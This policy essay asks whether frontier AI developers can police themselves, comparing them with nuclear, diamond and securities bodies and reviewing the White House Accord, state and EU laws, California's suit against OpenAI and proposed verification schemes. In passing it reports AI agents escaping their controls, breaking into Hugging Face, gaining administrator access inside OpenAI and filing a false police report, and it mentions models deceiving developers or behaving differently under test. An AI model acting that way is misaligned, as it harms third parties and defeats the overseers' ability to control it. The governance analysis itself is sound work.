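The club was so effective because a dishonest dealer's victim was usually another member, who knew who had cheated him and had every reason to complain. It gave outsiders no comparable protection. In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone funded their wars partly by selling diamonds, which entered the ordinary trade. The villagers they attacked couldn't bring a case before the club. The industry changed its practices after campaigners exposed the trade and the United Nations imposed sanctions. In 2003, governments began running a certification scheme for rough diamonds, the Kimberley Process, which has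 had serious gaps.

AI companies resemble the dealers when they share information about jailbreaks, because a company that gets nothing in return will notice and can stop sharing. Someone harmed by a criminal's misuse of a model is more like the villagers, because the victim may never learn which model was used and has no standing with the developer's peers.

Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, find a similar limit in other industries. American railways, for instance, agreed on time zones and signals by themselves. A railway that kept its own time would mostly have inconvenienced itself, so nobody had to force it to join. Companies don't have the same incentive to adopt safety measures that mainly protect strangers.

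### Which conditions hold for frontier AI?

| Condition | Nuclear | Chemicals | Securities | Groundwater | Diamonds | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes | No | No | In some basins | No | Yes |
| Members suffer from each other's misconduct | Strongly | Somewhat | Somewhat | Strongly | Strongly | Somewhat |
| Others can observe conduct | Yes, through long inspections | Emissions yes, safety less so | Partly | Yes, through published figures | Yes, the victim knows | Poorly |
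| Members fear the penalty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The state backs the private rules | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Rarely needed | A little |

Having few members helps but doesn't seem essential, since FINRA and the diamond dealers succeeded with thousands. Serious penalties look more important. Responsible Care is the only one of the five without them, and the only one that shows little success at its main task. Five cases can't prove this, particularly because researchers have also tested Responsible Care the most rigorously.

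Frontier AI's clearest advantage in policing itself is that it has few companies. They also share a reputation, which gives them some reason to cooperate. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appeared in industries that the public and government distrusted, and AI is increasingly distrusted too. But Three Mile Island stopped the American nuclear industry from growing for decades, whereas AI companies kept growing after their agents broke into other people's systems in 2026. Developers may therefore not yet believe that a rival's accident could ruin them.

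AI safety is harder to observe than water use or nuclear plant operation. A watermaster can read a meter, and an INPO team can watch nuclear plant operators handle a simulated emergency. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of safety, and a model may behave differently during a test than in normal use. Better methods could solve some of these problems, but probably not as quickly as developers release new models.

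Frontier AI most plainly fails to meet the condition that expulsion be a serious penalty. A developer that left the Frontier Model Forum would lose access to some warnings but keep its customers, investors and computing power. Cloud providers or insurers could change that by dealing only with members in good standing, as the nuclear insurer effectively does. The law could also make membership a condition of doing business, as it does for brokers.

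Competition also makes self-policing harder for AI companies. King and Lenox note that regulation reduced competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility lost little by showing a rival how it ran its plant. AI developers guard their methods and compete for the same customers. They are more like oil companies in this respect, and the oil-spill commission warned that fears about trade secrets and antitrust law would make it harder to create an oil-industry equivalent of INPO. Even City Journal, which is published by a free-market think tank and favours self-regulation for AI, describes the industry as "wired for competition, not collaboration".

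INPO and Responsible Care both followed disasters. Three Mile Island warned the nuclear industry with damage that stayed mostly inside the plant, and the utilities founded INPO within nine months. The attack on Hugging Face might be a similar warning for AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning their standards body within about two months of it. But when the utilities founded INPO, they already had a regulator that could close their plants.

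## How far does the private system already depend on the state?

No federal agency licenses AI developers the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. But companies often change their behaviour because of what a government might do, and American states and the European Union already have some power to penalise developers.

### Acting before the law does

In *Games Real Actors Play* (1997), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf used the term "shadow of hierarchy" for negotiations in which people reach an agreement partly because someone above them could otherwise impose one. Companies act in the shadow of the state when they regulate themselves because they expect a law if they don't. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), by Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert, examined voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries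 and found that the threat of legislation was an important reason for companies to commit themselves.

The threat of a law works best when it is serious but avoidable. Suppose a law would cost a developer $2 billion, and good behaviour would lower the chance of that law from 50% to 30%. Good behaviour is then worth $400 million to the developer. If it lowers the chance only from 5% to 3%, it is worth $40 million, and if the law will pass whatever the company does, it is worth nothing. The threat also favours precautions that legislators notice, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. And since preventing a law helps every company in the industry, each has a reason to leave the good behaviour to its rivals.

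The claim that companies' safety efforts depend on fear of regulation is useful only if some evidence could count against it. Otherwise, because a government could always act, a sceptic could attribute anything good a company does to that fear.

Timing alone is weak evidence that state pressure made a company act, because a scandal alarms customers, employees and officials at the same time. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. The company must have negotiated the terms earlier, so the lawsuit can't have caused them. The state's investigation was already under way and might have contributed, but so might the company's own worry about its agents.

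Comparing companies that face different threats of regulation is more informative. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett did this for American factories in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Toxic emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and they took higher membership as a sign that stricter laws were more likely. The comparison isn't perfect, because members could also have put pressure on factories directly by organising protests. A similar study of AI could compare developers just above and just below the size at which a law's duties begin.

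What companies do when the threat of regulation recedes also tests the theory. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits it, since one of the company's stated reasons was the American government's turn against safety regulation.

Some conduct clearly came before any legal duty. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and it moved 150 engineers to security and reliability work months before the agent attacks became public. But governments were usually involved in some way. HS Today's *Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies Make Voluntary Commitments to Manage the Risks* shows that when seven companies made their promises to President Biden in July 2023, the White House announced in the same statement that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The companies' internal emails would be better evidence of their motives than these events,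 and a lawsuit could make those emails public.

### The White House Accord

The best-known recent promise came out of a White House meeting on 29 September 2026. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
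2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

The design is sensible and resembles what banks already do. But the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge, as National Law Review points out. It doesn't say who counts as independent, what an auditor must test, whether anyone will publish the results, or what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies share no common auditor or testing method.

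Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Accord therefore leaves out two big cloud providers that could have pressured developers.

Under the timetable set on 3 December, the internal teams and external auditors are due by the end of that month. Each company is also to announce by then how it will put its controls in place, and to have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027. The deadline for the board committee is less firm, as CNA quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim to" have it meet by the end of January.

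The dates make the Accord easier to check, though a company that misses one breaks no law. From January, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and people will notice if it doesn't answer. But a company could meet the deadline by hiring an auditor for a very narrow job, and because the standards are internal, the companies may end up writing their own.

It is hard to say how much fear of regulation contributed to all this. The threat of federal regulation looked weak in September. Trump had ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Accord says only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes another line, in which the companies promise to carry out the controls whether or not anyone requires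 them to.

The threat had grown by the time the companies agreed to dates. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Incoming committee chairs promised investigations. The companies may have wanted something to show the new Congress, but the administration had its own reason to prove that what Trump called self-policing could work.

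Another check may follow soon after the last deadline. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, and its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The government as a tester

In June 2026 Trump had ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their public release. Neither that scheme nor the Accord forces a developer to do anything, so the two are more compatible than Crowell & Moring's analysis suggests. The law firm read the Accord as a move in the opposite direction, towards companies policing themselves.

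The order built on existing practice. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, test their major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. CAISI can tell a company what it finds, but it can't stop a release under these agreements.

Government testers are still useful, partly because some of what they know is secret. A private evaluator can't easily judge whether a model's answers reveal the design of a nuclear weapon, because the information needed to recognise a dangerous answer is classified. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. In such cases the developer depends more on the state's knowledge than on its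 power to punish. The Ostroms would have called this arrangement polycentric, but it doesn't show that private bodies can manage without government.

### What the law requires and what it leaves to companies

Developers also have legal duties, most of them recent.

| Law | Start date | Main duties | What the company decides | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Its thresholds, tests and safeguards, and whether to release | $1 million per violation |
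| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | How to meet these duties | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

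Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law of its own, SB 315.

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its full requirements apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It specifies which subjects a company's framework must address, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks and whether outsiders help assess them, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. It also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

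SB 53 mainly turns a company's own rules into legal duties. The dispute over whether OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards would otherwise have been mainly about the company's reputation, but under the law the attorney general could take OpenAI to court. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The law also gives companies another reason to write vague rules.

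Its definition of an incident leaves a large gap. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only in some circumstances. A developer may therefore not have to report agents that break into a company's servers without hurting anyone.

The fines are small for the largest developers. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about eight minutes. A company that obeys SB 53 probably does so to avoid a court finding that it broke its own safety rules. The penalty still works partly through reputation, but now a public official can investigate and a judge can decide who is right.

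The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law, without the ban and with much lower fines. The final law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

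The European rules are the strictest of the three. A provider of a model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, has to reduce that risk as well as describe it. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model and, in a serious case, order the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It could also fine Anthropic up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year.

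Even so, the EU leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does. Companies that sign agree to write a safety framework, much as they had promised in Seoul, and in many cases to let independent evaluators test their models.

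This arrangement deliberately relies on the threat of state enforcement. Companies get a flexible code that they helped to shape, and a regulator can act if they ignore it. It is uncertain whether the regulator will. As of early December 2026, no fines were publicly known under SB 53 or the European rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers were only four months old by then, so the lack of fines is little evidence of how strict it will be.

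### California sues OpenAI

The largest enforcement action so far relies on older and much more general laws, which were not written with AI in mind. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of its civil code on public nuisances, which are activities that harm or endanger a whole community.

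The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it gave assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately left safeguards out of its experimental models, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the nuisance claim is that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

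California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. An agent can escape its controls without breaking into anything, so these incidents were not necessarily attacks on other companies.

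If the number is right, a state investigation uncovered something that evaluators, insurers and journalists had not. But the state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It accuses the company of stonewalling and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with the attorney general (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).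 No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from unlawful ones. It also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer who saw a misleading statement. The court order probably matters most, because a judge could supervise OpenAI's testing for years and punish it for disobeying.

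OpenAI has a reasonable complaint that the lawsuit could discourage disclosure. It had begun to disclose some of the incidents in the suit voluntarily, and other developers may now decide to disclose less. A duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, because an honest company would no longer reveal more than its rivals. The state's use of OpenAI's own assurances gives companies a reason to keep their safety promises, but it could also lead them to make fewer.

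The case gives some support to people who oppose new AI laws, because California was able to sue under existing laws without waiting for legislation on frontier models. But a lawsuit by the state is government enforcement, so the case is better evidence for relying on existing laws than for doing without government. The state also sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years.

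Part of OpenAI's internal oversight also rests on an agreement with the state. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed the company to restructure in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Delaware's attorney general, who also had to approve the restructuring, said that the committee could halt a release. Because the agreement is binding, OpenAI can't abolish the committee at will.

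Other cases could follow. Fifteen states are demanding answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Four days before California sued, several nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges, among other things, that AI agents submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police and tried to hack a university's digital library.

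Private groups like these nonprofits can use public courts to enforce safety, but doing so is harder for them than for the state. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have generally had to show that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. A group that objects to a danger to everyone may struggle to show such a loss, and the attorney general doesn't have to.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

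Companies also need the government to tolerate what may be their most valuable safety measure, an agreement to slow development. Such an agreement is the obvious solution if each developer would slow down provided the others did too, but American antitrust law may forbid it. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit what competitors produce. A promise by the leading developers to delay their next models would look a lot like an agreement to limit production.

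A safety motive may not be a defence under antitrust law. An American engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that a group can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and that anyone who thinks so should ask Congress to change the law.

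The courts have reason to be suspicious of agreements between companies, because it can be hard for an outsider to tell whether the companies have agreed to be careful or to avoid effort. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay their introduction. The companies settled without admitting it.

Much cooperation is still fairly safe under antitrust law. A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did. Rivals may usually share warnings about jailbreaks or write technical standards, as long as they don't use them to divide the market or keep others out. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have to be careful about this. In 1982 the Supreme Court held an engineering society liable after people connected with one manufacturer used its safety code to discredit a competitor's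 product. Developers of open models who fear that the new body will shut them out could make a similar claim.

It is harder to judge whether public statements such as "we will pause if the others do" violate antitrust law. No American court has ruled on a pause for AI safety, and a good lawyer might persuade a court to weigh the benefits. But few executives would want to be the test case, since a criminal violation can bring up to ten years in prison and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

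The government could permit AI companies to cooperate on safety in several ways. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, although its answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements whose members gain a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the pandemic. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption for AI safety. The White House Accord, a one-page statement signed by the president, provides none of this protection because a president can't suspend a statute that way.

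Defenders of private ordering have a strong argument that if antitrust law stops companies from being careful together, the government is part of the problem, and an exemption would permit cooperation without compelling it. But competitors allowed to limit output together could also raise prices or exclude a newcomer, so somebody would have to supervise them. The companies would also need a way to deal with a member that secretly kept training. Without the exemption, they couldn't sue it for breaking the agreement, because courts don't enforce illegal contracts.

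## What kinds of state backing are proposed, and what could go wrong with them?

An antitrust exemption would let developers cooperate on safety but wouldn't require them to. Under other proposals, developers that don't take part would face consequences ranging from missing out on a subsidy to being banned from releasing their models.

### Rewards for safety

A government could reward careful developers by paying part of the cost of their safety work, or by buying AI services only from companies that let outsiders test their models. A developer that refused would lose the money but face no other penalty.

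In the illustrative spending model used earlier, a company with $50 billion to lose would cut the risk to the level the public wants only if someone else paid 99 cents of every dollar it spent on safety. Under this model, the subsidy would cost taxpayers about $342 million and reduce the expected harm by nearly $5 billion. But a company that pays only one cent of each dollar has a strong incentive to label its ordinary engineering "safety", and nobody can yet measure safety well enough to subsidize results rather than spending. A subsidy also does little to restrain a company that expects its next model to be worth far more.

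### California's voluntary verifiers

On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates official recognition for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to decide how auditors qualify and what would make them lose recognition, such as false statements or conflicts of interest. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors.

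Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. A developer therefore can't agree to pay more for a favourable result, but the auditor still has a reason to please a company that might hire it again. If someone sues a developer, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A court would probably have considered a good audit even without this law.

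An early version of the bill offered developers much more, as the amendments collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified developer was sued over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption, which was most of a developer's reason to take part. Customers or insurers could still demand an IVO's approval, and the state's recognition would then help them tell a serious auditor from a poor one.

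### A safe harbour for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several competing private bodies, each with its own standards and methods. Developers could choose whether to join one. A member that met a higher standard of care than the law normally expects would get a safe harbour from paying damages when a customer misuses its model. A developer that stayed out would face the same lawsuits as now.

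The value of the safe harbour to a developer depends on how likely the developer would be to lose in court without it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a criminal uses a company's model to do $1 billion of damage. If the victims would win in court half the time, the safe harbour is worth $5 million a year, several times the likely cost of a moderately thorough audit. If they would win one time in fifty, it is worth only $200,000 a year, and the developer may decide not to get audited.

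This reward would shift losses onto victims. For example, if a criminal used a model to help shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital could no longer recover its losses from the developer. The public gains only if the private body prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. That is plausible, since lawsuits come late and judges may know little about AI, but a lenient body would leave victims unprotected as well as uncompensated. The safe harbour covers only misuse by customers, so it apparently wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents.

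### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019 that governments create a market in regulation. The government sets the results it wants, for example a limit on how much a model may help a novice make a weapon. Licensed private regulators compete to find good ways of testing for those results. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, whereas developers can legally stay out of Ball's scheme.

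Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory in *Both Eyes Open* to study when such a market would work. In their model, two companies race for a prize. A careless company moves faster but may cause a disaster that wipes out its gains. Suppose it moves 1.5 times as fast and has a 50% chance of disaster, and that the prize is worth 1 for each year of a careful race. Two careful companies expect 0.5 each, ignoring the small cost of precautions, while two careless ones expect only 0.375 each. But a careless company racing a careful one expects 0.75, and the careful one gets nothing. A company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless therefore expects about 0.56 from being careless and 0.25 from being careful.

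If a regulator catches and stops half of all careless companies, being careful is worth 0.5 on average and being careless about 0.33, so companies choose to be careful. With these invented numbers, the regulator has to catch more than a third of careless companies to change their behaviour.

A thorough regulator costs more to run than a cursory one, so the government has to make the effort worthwhile. A flat fee wouldn't do that, because both kinds of regulator would receive the same amount. A bounty for each careless company caught also fails if, as Bova and colleagues assume, companies can see how hard their regulator works before they decide how careful to be. Suppose the bounty is $3 million and being thorough costs an extra $1 million. Companies behave well under a thorough regulator, which then catches nobody and loses $1 million. A cursory regulator catches nobody either, but spends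 nothing extra. Regulators therefore stop trying, and companies become careless again.

Bova and colleagues instead recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays each regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe conduct it should have caught.

| Regulator | How companies respond | Regulator's profit with a bounty | Regulator's profit with vigilant incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
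| Thorough | They take precautions | −$1 million | $2 million |
| Cursory | They cut corners | $0 | $0 if the government finds out, $3 million if it doesn't |

The weak point is the government's ability to discover failures. If it discovers only a quarter of them, a cursory regulator can expect $2.25 million and does better than a thorough one. For the thorough regulator to do better in this example, the government has to discover more than a third. Bova and colleagues accept that vigilant incentives need a government that can monitor AI well, so the design reduces how much officials have to know but still depends on their monitoring.

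In simulations, regulatory markets balanced safety against needless delay much better than direct government regulation did, though both could slow companies down when the real risk was low. But the simulations had 50 companies and 50 regulators, and frontier AI has far fewer of each. The model also matches companies with regulators, so no company can shop around for a lenient one. When bond sellers could shop around, credit-rating agencies gave higher ratings.

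### The FRONTIER Act

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would put much of this into federal law. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, notes that each developer could choose which licensed IVO to hire.

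The IVO could see a developer's unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer that broke the verification rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $10 million.

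The bill's rule for revoking licences resembles vigilant incentives. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a proper remedy that the developer ignored. That gives an IVO a good reason to check models carefully, though it would still depend on a client that could replace it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a surprisingly weak standard. It defines risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $50 billion, so it could meet this standard if its expected benefits were $60 billion, even if a cheap safeguard would remove most of the danger. The department's regulations might be stricter than the Act's definition.

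### The bar on state laws

The FRONTIER Act is often confused with an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June. At a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, attacked a three-year bar on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) places the bar in the proposed Frontier AI Act, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) places it in the Great American AI Act.

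The June draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI, while leaving them free to regulate how people use it. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bar and the new federal duties would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July bill is narrower and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reports. However, the official summary gives no end date for this bar, so it might last much longer than three years.

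On 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the bar on state laws with a federal minimum standard, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. She hadn't published the new text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. He still hoped to pass the summer's legislation before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and has to be reintroduced. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 normally needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto whatever they pass.

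### A supervised industry body

A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) like FINRA, which oversees US brokers, would give developers more control over the rules and less freedom to leave. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could become an SRO if Congress made membership compulsory and gave an agency power over it.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) could have its inspectors learn the technology from the people who build it, and could use members' fees to pay them more than the civil service does. But half a dozen developers would have a lot of influence over a body funded by their fees, and newcomers would have little. The government supervisor also has to be involved in the harshest decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA, the brokerage industry's SRO, probably couldn't expel a broker before the SEC could review the decision, because a private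 body may not use that much public power on its own.

### Government review before release

The most coercive of these designs requires a developer to get the government's approval before releasing a model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced such a bill, the American AI Security Act, on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a powerful new model and details of its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

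Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to do this job. He is right that they lack access to classified knowledge, and a review before release could prevent harm that a lawsuit can only compensate for afterward. But the review starts only when a company wants to release a model, so it would miss accidents during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

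If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This rule would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by doing nothing. The 2025 federal government shutdown lasted 43 days, longer than the basic review period. If developers had needed approval before release, the same shutdown could have held up every new model.

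| Design | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who can punish a developer | What staying out costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Government sets conditions | Officials or auditors | Nobody, but payments can stop | The reward |
| SB 813 | California identifies standards, IVOs propose methods | An IVO, if the developer hires one | Courts, as before | Almost nothing |
| Ball's certification | Competing private bodies | The same bodies | Courts, if the developer isn't certified | Lawsuits over customers' misuse |
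| Regulatory markets | Government sets targets, private regulators choose methods | Licensed private regulators | Private regulators and government | The right to operate |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, above a federal minimum | Auditors, plus licensed IVOs for the largest developers | Commerce Department, federal and state attorneys general | Daily fines |
| Supervised SRO | Members, with government approval | The SRO | The SRO, under government review | The right to operate |
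| Gottheimer-Lawler bill | Government | NSA | Government | The right to release a model |

### Regulation that serves the regulated

Opponents of compulsion doubt that governments would use these powers well. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies gain a lot from a favourable rule and will spend heavily to get it, while millions of customers each pay so little extra that they barely notice. America's Civil Aeronautics Board controlled which airlines could fly which routes, and it admitted no new major airline from 1938 to 1978.

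Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules win public support. Baptists publicly argued for a ban on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist with large investments in AI, cast AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of big AI companies as bootleggers who want government protection from start-ups and open models.

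Audits can burden small companies more than large ones. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $50 million in revenue 2% of its sales, but a negligible share of Anthropic's. Other groups also have an interest in these laws. Auditors would get work from them, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, as the source of California's bill. Ball was a Fathom fellow when he wrote his paper. These interests don't make either proposal wrong, but legislators should also hear from people with no stake in the market for verification.

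The current bills partly answer the objection by putting most duties on the biggest companies. This makes them a poor way to keep small developers out, although officials or lobbyists could change the thresholds later. Aviation history also suggests giving a regulator narrow powers. Congress abolished the board that restricted competition but kept the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates safety.

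But private checkers can still be captured by the companies they check. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An IVO that a developer chooses and can replace would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, but would have a similar reason to please the company.

### What officials don't know

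Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), argued that central planners can't gather all the practical knowledge scattered among the people who do the work. AI seems an especially hard case because the people who understand the newest models mostly work for the companies that build them, and what they know goes out of date within months.

Ball gives the example of early rules, many of which identified dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. Developers then found that they could greatly improve an existing model with further training, and many of the thresholds missed the resulting "reasoning" models. Legislators learned from this, and the FRONTIER Act now counts that further training. But it lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, officials will have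 to ask Congress for a new law.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a worse example. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured tests. The bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

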